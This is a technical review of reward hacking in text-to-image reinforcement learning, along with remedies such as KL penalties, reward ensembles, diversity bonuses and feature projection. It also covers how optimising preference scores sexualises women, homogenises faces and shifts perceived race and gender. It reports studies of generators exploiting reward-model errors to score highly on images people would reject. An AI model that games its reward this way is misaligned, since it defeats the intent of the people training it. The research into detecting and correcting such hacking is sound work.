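In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared the faults that different rewards cause. They tuned Janus-Pro, an open model that builds an image piece by piece instead of removing noise, for about 3,000 steps. The four rewards were HPS alone, the object detector Grounding DINO, a vision-language model that scores how well an image matches the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector.

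Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, and the objects became less faithful to the prompt. The measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector and the vision-language judge produced plain scenes with the requested object in the middle, and these images scored lower for appearance. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier progress, but the colours stayed unnatural.

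Structural faults appeared under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one sound image and one containing such a fault. HPS scored the sound image higher in 108 pairs, close to the 101 expected by chance. A widely used aesthetic predictor did so in 84 pairs and ImageReward in 133. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Most of these rewards barely penalise malformed limbs, so training against them is unlikely to prevent such faults.

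The amount of harm from over-optimisation depends on the starting model. On WISE, a benchmark that GPT-4o grades, HPS training raised the realism of the smaller Janus-Pro's images from 0.36 to 0.45 and improved their aesthetic quality and match to prompts. The larger Janus-Pro started from a higher level. Its aesthetic quality rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but its realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and its overall grade dropped below that of the untuned model. This is probably because the weaker model had more room for real improvement. If so, a reward that helped an older generator may harm a newer one.

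To address the missing realism, Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, which prompts a vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score. It scored the image without artefacts higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the larger model's realism to 0.66 but reversed some of the gain in looks, which fell to 0.58.

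### Wrong values and wrong scores

Two different failures can produce a high-scoring generator that nobody wants. If g(x) is how well an image serves the real goal, the gap between the score and the goal is

r(x) − g(x) = [v(x) − g(x)] + e(x)

The bracketed term is the difference between what the raters valued and the real goal. An optimiser can follow the raters' preferences and still miss that goal if they valued the wrong thing or their task left something out. The remaining term, e(x), is the reward model's error in predicting the raters' preferences, and exploiting it produces images that the raters would reject.

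The object detector encouraged plain, centred scenes mostly because the reward had no term for how interesting a scene was. The detector was right that the objects were easy to detect. The duplicated limbs come from errors in the reward model, at least for HPS, because annotators judging quality would be unlikely to choose them. Over-saturation is harder to classify, because some raters may like vivid colour in a single comparison and the reward model may exaggerate that preference.

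To check whether the reward model predicts raters' preferences correctly, researchers could show the original raters, or people like them, images from before and after tuning. If the raters prefer the new images, the predictions are correct and the problem is what the model rewards. If they prefer the old ones, the predictions are wrong. This test would not catch a bias towards attractive faces if the raters also prefer them.

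Correcting errors in the score requires more accurate scoring, for example by having people judge the tuned generator's images. Correcting the values behind the score requires asking raters a different question or changing the objective. Most restraints researchers use limit how far the generator is optimised against the score or how much weight suspicious scores carry, but correct neither the errors nor the values.

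### Why scoring single images removes variety

A generator can lose variety because the form of its reward doesn't account for it. Chen and colleagues use the term preference mode collapse for a generator's convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring images. They built DivGenBench to measure it, with 3,200 prompts divided equally between faces, artistic styles, layouts and tones such as brightness. Each prompt asks for a specific attribute, as in "A painting in the style of Rococo", so the benchmark tests whether a model can still produce variety on request, not what it produces by default from a neutral prompt.

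The face prompts combine three age groups, six ethnicities, two genders and 40 features such as arched eyebrows. A face-recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the metric is the average similarity between all pairs. This average rose from 0.280 for the original FLUX to 0.391 after Flow-GRPO training on HPSv2.1, so the faces grew more alike even though the prompts described different people. The score for coverage of artistic styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044.

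People also noticed the loss of variety. Twenty evaluators compared image sets from five models and chose the set that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the original FLUX model's set 26.7% of the time and the Flow-GRPO model's set 7.7%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain the collapse with an equation from evolutionary theory. Suppose the images for one prompt fall into K kinds, such as different compositions or lighting. Kind k makes up a share w_k of the output and has an average reward r_k. If the reward judges each image alone, the total to maximise is the sum of w_k r_k, and the shares change as

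dw_k/dt = w_k (r_k − r_avg)

where r_avg is the average reward over the whole output. Any kind that scores above the average grows and any kind below it shrinks. As the low scorers disappear, the average rises, so kinds that were once above it begin to shrink too. Eventually only the kind with the highest average reward remains.

The size of the score advantage affects only how quickly the higher-scoring kind displaces the other. If two kinds start with equal shares and one scores 0.1 higher, the ratio of its share to the other's after time t is exp(0.1t). The favoured kind reaches 73% at t = 10 and more than 99% at t = 50. With an advantage of 0.01, reaching the same shares takes ten times as long.

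The analysis simplifies, because a real network can't adjust each share independently and the average reward of a kind changes as its images improve, but it shows how the KL penalty helps. If all images of one kind have the same reward, the best solution under the penalty gives kind k a share proportional to its original share times exp(r_k/β). The equation reaches these same shares at t = 1/β. The penalty in effect stops the process partway, so every kind still appears, though some may be rare.

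### Staying close to the original model

The KL penalty is the standard way to limit over-optimisation, and He and colleagues measured its benefits and drawbacks. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps with GenEval accuracy as the reward. They also measured HPSv3 and diversity, the average difference between images of the same prompt, but used neither as a reward.

| Training | GenEval accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
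|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The KL penalty preserved almost all of the original variety and improved HPSv3, but it reduced task accuracy by 13 points. All three tuned models omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that magnifies trivial differences in reward. Without a KL penalty, omitting the division helped only a little. With the division and no penalty, HPSv3 was 6.73 and diversity was 15.6.

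The accuracy lost to the penalty can include real skill. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained models to draw between one and nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. Training raised this to 28% without a penalty, 27% with a mild one (β = 0.01), and only 9% with a stronger one (β = 0.04). The penalty grows with any departure from the original model, good or bad, so it also tends to preserve the original's faults, including skews in who appears in its images.

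Early stopping limits the same drift by ending training before quality declines. It requires no extra training, but it needs a reliable way to tell when quality has peaked. Kim and colleagues chose the earliest checkpoint at which the largest number of images beat the original model's, as scored by the reward model used in training. With this method, a poor reward model both misdirects training and leads to stopping at the wrong time. Human judgements or a held-out score would avoid relying on the same model for both, though a held-out score can have blind spots, as ImageReward did on FLUX. Early stopping also ends training for every prompt at once, even if results for some could still improve while others have already deteriorated.

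### Using disagreement between reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an image that fools one may not fool the others. The simplest ensemble averages their scores. Kim and colleagues also tested a version that subtracts a penalty when the models disagree:

ensemble reward = mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

They combined this with a confidence adjustment called TextNorm, which compares the score for the real prompt c with the scores for similar but wrong prompts c_j:

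r_norm(x, c) = exp(r(x, c)/τ) / [exp(r(x, c)/τ) + Σ_j exp(r(x, c_j)/τ)]

The setting τ controls how sharply the scores are compared. For "a photo of two dogs", a language model or a simple rule supplies alternatives such as "a photo of three dogs". If the image scores almost as well on one of these, the reward model can't distinguish two dogs from three, and the adjusted score drops towards one half.

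On TIA2, PickScore alone ranked 76.4% of pairs correctly. TextNorm raised this to 78.0%, and adding ImageReward as a second model raised it to 82.2%, so most of the gain came from the ensemble. The wrong prompts had to be similar to the real one, and using random prompts instead lowered accuracy to 64.1%. Kim and colleagues tuned the method's settings on the same benchmark, which may have inflated these results.

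Independent annotators then judged images from tuned generators. After supervised training on high-scoring images, the TextNorm version won about twice as many comparisons as it lost on how well images matched the prompt, with similar image quality. Reinforcement learning improved the match further but made the images look worse. Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because the TIA2 annotators had mainly judged how well images matched the text. If so, the score gives too little weight to image quality, and making it more confident about text match can't correct that.

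Ensembles also fail when their members share a fault. Averaging HPS with the aesthetic predictor would do little to prevent malformed limbs, because neither reliably penalises them. When Chen and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on HPSv2.1 plus CLIP, the similarity between faces returned to the original model's level (0.276), but style coverage remained below the original's, at 0.133 compared with 0.179.

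GARDO uses disagreement between reward models to select which images receive the KL penalty. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share that it beats on two other models, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% on the others gets 0.75, a sign that its high score may be false. The penalty applies only to the images with the largest differences, around 10%. GARDO also replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the tuned model whenever the two differ too much, so that the penalty doesn't stop the tuned model from improving.

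In the table above, GARDO matched the accuracy of training without a penalty and had the highest diversity. Its HPSv3 score was much higher than without a penalty, but lower than the scores of the original model and the ordinary KL penalty. Part of the extra diversity comes from a separate component, which multiplies an image's advantage by its distance from the most similar image in the group. This applies only to images that score above the group's average, so low-scoring images aren't rewarded for being unusual. Without this component, diversity was 19.98.

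GARDO's main limitation is that it needs other reward models that make different errors. All the preference-trained models that Mannering and colleagues audited gave higher scores to more attractive faces, so comparing them would be unlikely to flag that preference. Resetting the reference also removes the fixed link to the original model, so the generator may move far from it overall even if each stage stays close to the one before.

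### Rewarding variety

DiverseGRPO changes an image's reward to depend on the other images generated for the same prompt. It measures how different the images are, using a network trained to match human judgements of similarity, and sorts them into clusters. Each image then receives a bonus proportional to √(N/n_k), where N is the number of images and n_k is the size of its cluster. With 16 images, this factor is 4 for an image in a cluster of its own and 1.03 for each image in a cluster of 15. The generator can therefore keep producing a rare kind of image even if it scores slightly below the common kind.

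DiverseGRPO also changes when the generator has to stay near the original model. Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the denoising steps accounts for about 66% of the variety among finished images, because those steps settle the overall layout. The usual KL penalty divides the difference between the two models by the variance of the noise at each step. Early steps have the most noise, so the penalty is weakest in the steps that most affect variety. DiverseGRPO removes the division and applies the constraint only to the first four steps, leaving later steps unconstrained.

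Across three combinations of generator and reward model, variety was 14% to 19% higher with DiverseGRPO than with Flow-GRPO, and the quality scores were equal or slightly better. The researchers ran Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty because the penalty slowed improvement too much, so the comparison doesn't establish that DiverseGRPO beats a well-chosen penalty. Variety still declined during training with DiverseGRPO, but more slowly. The bonus rewards any visible difference, so a generator could earn it by varying camera angles and backgrounds while showing the same sort of person.

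### Changing the reward signal

Chen and colleagues object that KL penalties and ensembles change the strength of the reward but not its direction. The objection is fair for the KL penalty, where β only scales the score, but less fair for ensembles, because a second reward can change which images score best.

Their own method, D2-Align, alters what HPSv2.1 compares an image with. HPSv2.1 turns the image and the prompt into vectors and scores how closely they align. Chen and colleagues noticed that it gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered picture for a prompt about minimalism, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score. D2-Align replaces such hand-picked words with a learned vector b. With e for the prompt's vector, it computes

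e₊ = normalise(e + b), e₋ = normalise(e − b), corrected prompt = e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋)

The method first keeps the generator fixed and learns b by maximising the corrected score on the generator's existing images. It then fixes b and tunes the generator on the corrected score. Nothing in the first stage explicitly targets gloss or over-rendering, so the evidence that b removes them has to come from the results.

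| Model | Tuning steps | HPSv2.1 | GenEval accuracy | Face similarity | Style coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | none | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 |
| Flow-GRPO | 300 | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 |
| DanceGRPO | 300 | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 |
| SRPO | 20 | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 |
| D2-Align | 20 | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 |

D2-Align gave up some of the HPSv2.1 score but produced more varied faces and styles than the original model. When 20 evaluators chose among images from these five models for 100 prompts, they preferred D2-Align's 48.2% of the time, compared with 20% for an even split. Some of the benefit may come from less optimisation, since SRPO, the other method run for 20 steps, also kept its variety. However, a step is not the same amount of training in every method, and D2-Align did better with its correction than without it. Its GenEval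 accuracy still ended slightly below the original model's.

Kim and Sim leave the reward model unchanged but train on a more cautious reading of it. They define the sharpness of the reward at an image as the largest drop in score that a small change to the image can cause:

sharpness = r(x) − min r(x + δ), over all changes δ smaller than ρ

A score that collapses after an invisible change to an image probably doesn't reflect anything a person would value. During tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These figures come from a single training run, in which sharpness and quality could both have changed over time without one causing the other.

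More direct evidence comes from tuning on the lowest score in the neighbourhood of each image instead of the image's own score. Kim and Sim approximate that minimum with one small step against the gradient, and they make a similar adverse change to the generator's weights. With the ordinary score, AlignProp, which passes gradients back through a random number of denoising steps, raised HPSv2.1 from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With the lowest nearby score as the reward, it reached 32.02 on HPSv2.1 and 21.53 on PickScore. The gains on Stable Diffusion 3 were far smaller, with PickScore rising by less than 0.1 on the same set of prompts. Each update requires extra gradient calculations, and the method as tested needs a reward that supplies gradients. The evaluation relied mainly on other reward models, supported by a study with 17 people.

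Kim and Sim also checked for added bias by measuring how far the tuned images had moved from the original model's. The distance fell from 76.4 to 48.7 for one training method and rose from 88.8 to 92.9 for another. These figures are weak evidence about bias because an overall distance between two collections of images doesn't show who appears in them. Sharpness has a similar limit, because a broad, steady preference for glossy pictures or young faces survives tiny changes to the pixels, so the method would treat it as reliable.

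The decline can return with longer training, even with a restraint in place. When He and colleagues extended GARDO training from 600 to 1,400 steps on the text-writing task, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but the HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity fell from 21.60 to 21.03.

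## How optimising a preference score changes the people in the images

A small difference in score between two groups of people can greatly change how often a tuned generator depicts each group. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective gives the size of this change. Experiments with real generators show similar shifts, though not always of the size or in the direction the scores predict.

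### From a score gap to a demographic shift

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the exact solution for a single prompt. It adds a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities π(x) sum to one, and sets the derivative of the objective for each image to zero:

r(x) − β [log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) + 1] + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(x) = log π_ref(x) + r(x)/β + a constant, so π(x) is proportional to π_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β). Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out. The penalty weight β acts as the temperature, and when β is low, almost all the probability goes to the highest-scoring images.

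Adding up the probabilities of all the images that show group A, and likewise for group B, gives the odds between the groups:

tuned odds = original odds × (average of exp(r/β) over A's images) / (average of exp(r/β) over B's images)

Both averages are over the original model's images. If the two groups' scores have the same spread and A's are higher by a constant Δ, the ratio of averages is exp(Δ/β).

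Suppose a generator shows group A in 70% of its images for some prompt and group B in 30%. The reward model scores group A higher by Δ = 0.5, and β = 0.25. The original odds of group A are 70/30, or about 2.33. Tuning multiplies them by exp(Δ/β) = exp(2), or about 7.39, which gives 17.2. Group A then appears in about 94.5% of images and group B in 5.5%. If the reward model scored group B higher by the same amount, group B's share would rise from 30% to 76%.

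The multiplier does not depend on the starting shares, so tuning builds on the generator's existing skew. With the same gap and penalty, an even split becomes 88/12 and a 94/6 split becomes 99/1. A group that the original model never depicts stays at zero, however highly the reward model scores it.

The example assumes that training reaches the exact solution, that β and the scores are in the same units, and that the gap is constant. A difference in spread matters too. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, the multiplier becomes

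exp(Δ/β + (σ_A² − σ_B²)/(2β²))

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations. With no gap in the averages, standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2 and β = 0.25, the multiplier is about 1.5, which turns an even split into 60/40. The more variable group gains because more of its images have very high scores. Two groups with equal average scores may therefore still diverge under tuning.

Training can also concentrate the output more than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that models that generate one token at a time can learn to repeat a few high-scoring outputs much more easily than the exact solution, so a small β tends to cause mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward. The KL penalty opposes this pressure but does not remove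 its source. Neither argument is specific to images, but both imply that demographics can shift more than the score gap alone would cause.

### Sexualised images of women

Abdel Magid and colleagues studied what reward models do to the people in images by optimising the starting noise with a method called ReNO. They used three generators that turn noise into an image in a single step: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. ReNO repeats the following update 100 times:

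new noise = noise + η × gradient of [K(noise) + λ × R(image, prompt)]

R is the score, λ is its weight and η is the step size. K is a regularisation term that discourages noise that differs from the random noise the generator expects.

The researchers ran the optimisation separately with PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor. As a control, they used Incompression, a formula that depends only on the amount of fine detail in an image and is not trained on human choices or captions. They describe it as rewarding fine detail in the main text but as penalising it in the supplement.

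In the first experiment, prompts named a gender, often a race, and usually an everyday activity, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". A classifier rated each image's sexual content as neutral, low, medium or high, and the researchers counted the images rated above neutral. Optimising PickScore raised the share of such images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The largest rise for any pairing of generator and reward was 25 points, when PixArt-α was optimised for PickScore. In the published examples, clothing disappears and poses become sexualised, although neither change was requested in the prompt.

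The classifier might flag women more readily than men for the same clothing, but a second measure makes it less likely that this explains the whole difference. A segmentation program calculated how much of each visible person was bare skin, excluding the face. The increase under PickScore was 2.3 times as large for women as for men, compared with 2.7 times for the classifier. Bare skin is not sexual in itself, but each comparison uses the same prompt before and after optimisation, so the activity in the prompt can't account for the change.

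PickScore had a larger effect than any other reward, including CLIP, the network it started from, so its training data, Pick-a-Pic, is a plausible source of the effect. An earlier audit cited by Abdel Magid and colleagues found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, and some of the choices recorded in the dataset may have favoured sexual images.

### Neutral prompts and the shift towards White people

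The second experiment tested whether optimisation changes a person's perceived race or gender. It used neutral prompts for 15 occupations, such as one describing a doctor working in a hospital. The experiment needed starting images of Asian, Black, Latino and White men and women, but generators rarely produce some of these from neutral prompts, so the researchers searched for noise that would. They made reference pictures with prompts that named the race and gender, then adjusted the noise until CLIP scored the output as similar to these pictures. Searching with the neutral prompt often failed, so they started with a prompt that named the gender and switched to the neutral one halfway through.

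Although the search targeted the four racial groups equally, the race classifier labelled 1,114 of the 1,800 starting images as White, 461 as Black, 147 as Asian and 78 as Latino. The researchers then optimised each reward twice, once to raise the score and once to lower it.

| Reward | Non-White starts that became White, raising the score | Non-White starts that became White, lowering the score |
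|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% | 25.4% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 30.4% |
| CLIP | 36.2% | 13.9% |
| PickScore | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 19.9% | 27.4% |
| Incompression (control) | 19.6% | 10.5% |

Each percentage is the average of the rates for Asian, Black and Latino starting images, with each group weighted equally. When the researchers raised the HPS score, none of the Asian starting images stayed Asian, while 99% of the White ones stayed White. When they lowered it, 69% of the White ones stayed White and most of the rest became Black or Asian.

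Optimising for PickScore or the aesthetic predictor changed non-White people to White about as often as the control did. However, optimising for PickScore turned 16% of the starting images of White people into images of Black people, compared with 2% under the control. The shift towards White people therefore occurs with some reward models but not all.

Perceived gender also changed. Raising the ImageReward score turned about 39% of women into men, and raising the CLIP score did so for about 26%, compared with 9% under the control. Changes from man to woman were less common, at 10% for ImageReward and 13% for CLIP.

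### How well the controls answer the objections

Images found by such a search may be fragile, meaning that almost any change to the noise returns them to the generator's usual output. If that output mostly shows White people, the images would shift towards White people regardless of the reward. The control and reversed runs started from the same noise, so they show roughly how much fragility contributes. In those runs, between 10% and 30% of non-White starting images became White. Fragility could therefore explain 10 to 30 percentage points of the 89% that became White under HPS, but not the difference between raising and lowering the same score.

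Incompression alone would be a weak control, because changing an image's texture may disturb the person in it less than changing its content does. The reversed HPS runs are a better comparison, but they may understate fragility, since a reward that favours White people would push images away from depicting them when reversed. PickScore partly avoids both problems because it responds to content and its rate was similar in both directions (21% and 24%).

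The race classifier uses CLIP to compare each image with averages of real portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own race. HPS, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor also rely on CLIP, so optimising them might alter features that CLIP associates with White people without changing the race a human viewer perceives.

If this were the main cause, optimising CLIP itself should have produced the largest shift, but it produced less than half the shift that HPS did. ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, produced the second largest. BLIP is not a fully independent check, because rewards built on CLIP and BLIP can share faults. *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation* (2025) reports that both kinds give unduly low scores to richly detailed images. Having people label a sample of the images would settle the question more directly. The results on sexualised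 images avoid both problems, because they needed no search for starting noise and used other classifiers.

The rates for different rewards are not strictly comparable, because ReNO gives each its own weight λ to allow for differences in scale. PickScore may have moved fewer people towards White partly because it had less influence over the noise. Comparing each reward with its own reversed run avoids this problem.

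The study does not control for the difference between optimising noise and fine-tuning. ReNO can change each image as much as 100 updates allow, whereas fine-tuning changes one set of weights shared across all prompts and starting noises. The three generators are also distilled, meaning they were trained to produce images in one step by imitating slower models, and they may have biases of their own.

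### Fine-tuning on faces

Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned the weights of a diffusion model of celebrity faces on PickScore with DRaFT, passing the gradient through only the last denoising step. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 with AlignProp. After each of three passes through the training data, they generated 5,000 images and used an estimator to rate the attractiveness of the faces. The estimator was trained on ratings of real photographs, independently of any reward model, and matched 81% of the attractive-or-not labels in a validation set.

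Attractiveness scores rose on average over training in both models, and their spread narrowed. Part of the narrowing is an artefact of the scale, because scores near the top have less room to vary.

The researchers generated 1,000 faces with the celebrity model before and after tuning, using the same random noise both times. The tuned faces were younger and more often female, and faces that a classifier had labelled non-White often became White. The shift in race conflicts with the noise experiment, where optimising PickScore turned few people White. The choice of generator may explain this. If most of the celebrity model's faces were already White, a general loss of variety would remove the others even if PickScore did not score any race higher. The two experiments also used different race classifiers, which may have contributed.

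### Prompts for unattractive faces

Optimisation can also override an explicit request about how a person should look. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO with HPSv2.1 on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", making 5,000 images with each of three generators and updating the noise 20 times. With PixArt-α, the average estimated attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The images no longer matched the request, yet their average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348.

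SDXL-Turbo started at 0.49, so it had only partly followed the prompt, and rose to 0.69. This smaller change came with a smaller gain in score, from 0.282 to 0.309.

A longer run of 50 updates used prompts for an unattractive face, a face and an attractive face, with 100 PixArt-α images for each. Attractiveness rose for all three prompts. Perceived gender changed from male to female for 61 people and from female to male for 3. Nearly all changes in perceived age were towards younger groups, especially 16 to 24. The classifier labelled every face White before and after, so this run provides no evidence about race.

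These results show that any penalty HPSv2.1 gives for a face that contradicts the prompt was too small to prevent the change. They don't prove that HPSv2.1 ignores the word "unattractive", since the score may rise because optimisation also removes visual flaws. Users who ask for an ordinary or plain-looking person may no longer get one.

### Video models before and after tuning

Cai and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of generators before and after tuning, using video models. They began with two pairs of released models and made ten videos for each prompt. Three vision-language models labelled the people in 16 frames of each video, and the researchers used the majority label. The prompts for measuring gender covered 42 activities and named an ethnicity but no gender.

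Men appeared in 74% of ModelScope's videos and 76% of those from InstructVideo, a version of ModelScope tuned on HPSv2.0. They appeared in 88% of VideoCrafter-2's videos and 92% of those from T2V-Turbo-V1, a version of VideoCrafter-2 tuned on HPSv2.1 and two scorers of how well a video matches its text. Both shifts are small, and the second comparison can't isolate the effect of HPSv2.1 because the tuning also used the other two scorers.

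The researchers therefore tuned one base model themselves, a faster version of VideoCrafter-2, with one reward model at a time. These included two they had deliberately biased, one trained to score pictures of men higher and the other to score pictures of women higher. The next table shows the share of men, calculated from their results, beside each reward model's gender gap on still images. The gap is in standard deviations and is positive when pictures of men scored higher.

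| Reward used for tuning | Gender gap in the reward | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | n/a | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

In all five cases, the generator shifted towards the demographic groups that the reward scored higher. The two deliberately biased rewards differed only in their labels, so the contrast between 98% and 65% is good evidence that demographic preferences in the data pass through the reward model into the generator.

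A small average gap between a reward's scores for men and women on FLUX pictures does not predict a small shift in the images. HPSv2.0 multiplied the odds of showing a man by about 2.4. HPSv2.1 had a gap a sixth as large, but it divided those odds by nearly 6, a slightly stronger effect than that of the reward trained to prefer women. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective is only a rough guide here, because Cai and colleagues trained on reward gradients from video frames instead.

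This may be partly because HPSv2.1 gives attractive faces higher scores. In the face experiments, optimising the same reward made people look younger and changed men into women far more often than women into men. Optimisation could raise the score by making faces smoother and more youthful until the classifier labelled them as women, even if gender itself had little effect on the score.

The shift also varied by activity, so an average over all prompts can hide large changes for some of them. Tuning on the reward that preferred men had especially large effects on videos of exercising, rowing and cooking, while tuning on the reward that preferred women had large effects on those of baking, sleeping and sweeping.

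### Ethnicity in the same videos

Cai and colleagues measured ethnicity using prompts about "a person" and reported how far each group's share departed from an equal share. They describe HPSv2.1 tuning as reducing the overrepresentation of White people, because the departure fell from 0.64 to 0.43. The published figures are consistent only if the equal share depends on how many groups appeared. Four groups appeared in the base model's videos, so an equal share was 25%, but only two appeared after HPSv2.1 tuning, so it was 50%. Adding these equal shares to the reported departures shows that White people went from 89% of the videos to 93%.

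The same correction gives 87% after tuning on HPSv2.0 and 88% after tuning on PickScore. It also removes an apparent improvement in T2V-Turbo-V1, where the White share stayed at 89%. In InstructVideo, the share rose from 97% to 98%.

The small groups changed more in relative terms. Together, Black and East Asian people made up about 3% of the base model's videos, but neither group appeared after tuning on either version of HPS. HPSv2.0 had scored Middle Eastern people highest, and their share rose from 8% to 13%, as expected from those scores. HPSv2.1 had favoured Latino people, but the base model had shown none, so tuning had no examples to make more common. PickScore had favoured East Asian people, but their share fell from 1.7% to 0.5%. With ten videos for each of 42 prompts, that is a drop from seven videos to two, which could easily be chance.

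HPSv2.0 tuning also raised the share of videos in which the person's perceived gender stayed the same in all the sampled frames, from 88.5% to 98.3%. Cai and colleagues argue that this makes bias more persistent and harder to notice. But consistency also improves the video, whoever appears in it, because a change in a person's apparent gender between frames is a defect.

### Lost variety under DPO and GRPO

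Most of these experiments pass the reward's gradient into the noise or the generator. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* (ICML 2026) examined DPO and GRPO on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Tuning with CLIP-based rewards lowered the entropy of perceived race and gender, so the images showed a narrower range of people. The problem therefore also occurs with methods that don't use reward gradients.

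The study also tested a filter that removes demographic information from the reward before tuning. The filter restored most of the lost entropy while preserving image quality and the match to prompts. This suggests that the reward's demographic preferences caused most of the loss, since the filter should have made little difference if tuning reduced variety regardless of those preferences. However, such a filter might also remove other features that correlate with race or gender.

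### Biased scores and over-optimisation

A demographic shift may occur because the generator correctly follows a biased score, because optimisation has gone too far, or both. A biased score is the more likely cause if the reward model already favours the same group on ordinary images and if reversing the score reverses the shift. Over-optimisation is more likely if the images get worse at something the score was meant to measure, or if rare groups disappear even though they score no lower than common ones.

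The shift towards White people under HPS and ImageReward mainly reflects bias in the scores. Both models ranked White people highest in matched images, and lowering the scores for images of White people greatly reduced the shift. However, ReNO has no penalty for changing the person in the image, so even a slight preference could make nearly everyone White if the noise can keep moving in that direction. The 89% under HPS therefore does not show how strongly HPS prefers White people.

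The trend towards attractive faces also comes from optimising the score. The score partly reflects the raters' preferences, since people in the user study ranked attractive faces higher, so a more accurate reward model would not remove the trend. The loss of unattractive faces when the prompt asks for them is over-optimisation too, because HPSv2.1's annotators were supposed to consider how well the image matched the text, and the match got worse as the score rose.

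The cause of the sexualised images is still unclear. PickScore may have correctly predicted what Pick-a-Pic's users liked, or optimisation may have exploited an error in the score. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not compare scores for clothed and undressed versions of the same person, or ask people which they preferred.

In the video models, the direction of the gender shift matches the scores, but its size remains unexplained. The disappearance of Black and East Asian people and the celebrity model's shift towards White faces both fit a general loss of variety better than a racial preference, though the numbers are too small to be sure about the videos.

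Training the same generator at several values of β would help to separate the two causes. With a constant score gap Δ and no over-optimisation, the log-odds between two groups should change by Δ/β, so plotting them against 1/β should give a straight line with slope Δ. If the odds moved much further than would be expected from the gap measured on the original model's images, something other than that gap would have to be responsible.

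## Removing demographic preferences from the reward

If a biased score changes who appears in the images, the most direct remedy is to correct the score. Developers can filter a finished reward model's features or adjust its output. They can also change how they collect preferences or how they train the reward model on them. These remedies don't change the tuning algorithm, so the same corrected reward can be used for GRPO, for best-of-n selection, or to choose the winner in each DPO training pair.

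### Projecting demographics out of the features

A reward model built on CLIP turns an image into a feature vector, h, and the prompt into another vector, w. In the simplest case, the score is their dot product, w · h. If the image features encode perceived gender or race, images of one group can score higher than images of another for the same prompt.

The method in *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* removes demographic information before the reward is computed. Developers fit a linear probe once, on images labelled for perceived demographics. This simple classifier finds the directions in feature space along which the groups differ. The filter then subtracts the part of each image's features that lies along those directions, and the reward model scores what is left. Tuning needs no demographic labels.

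Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use the same operation on reward models for text. Their probe for a trait is the difference between the average features of examples with the trait and examples without it, scaled to length one:

p = (mean of h₊ − mean of h₋) / ‖mean of h₊ − mean of h₋‖

The projection is then

h_null = h − Σ_k α (p_k · h) p_k

Here the p_k are the directions to remove, made perpendicular to one another. Setting α = 1 removes them completely, and a smaller α removes them only partly.

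Suppose the features have two coordinates, the score is the first coordinate, and the gender direction is p = (0.6, 0.8). A picture of a man at (1.1, 0.8) scores 1.1, and a similar picture of a woman at (0.8, 0.4) scores 0.8. The man's component along p is 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.3, and subtracting 1.3p leaves (0.32, −0.24). The woman's component is 0.8, and subtracting 0.8p leaves the same point, so both pictures now score 0.32.

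The projection can also remove useful reward. If a sharper picture of the same woman lies at (1.0, 0.4), it scores 0.2 higher than the first picture before projection but only 0.128 higher afterwards. In this example sharpness and gender point in partly the same direction, so removing gender also removes 36% of the reward for sharpness.

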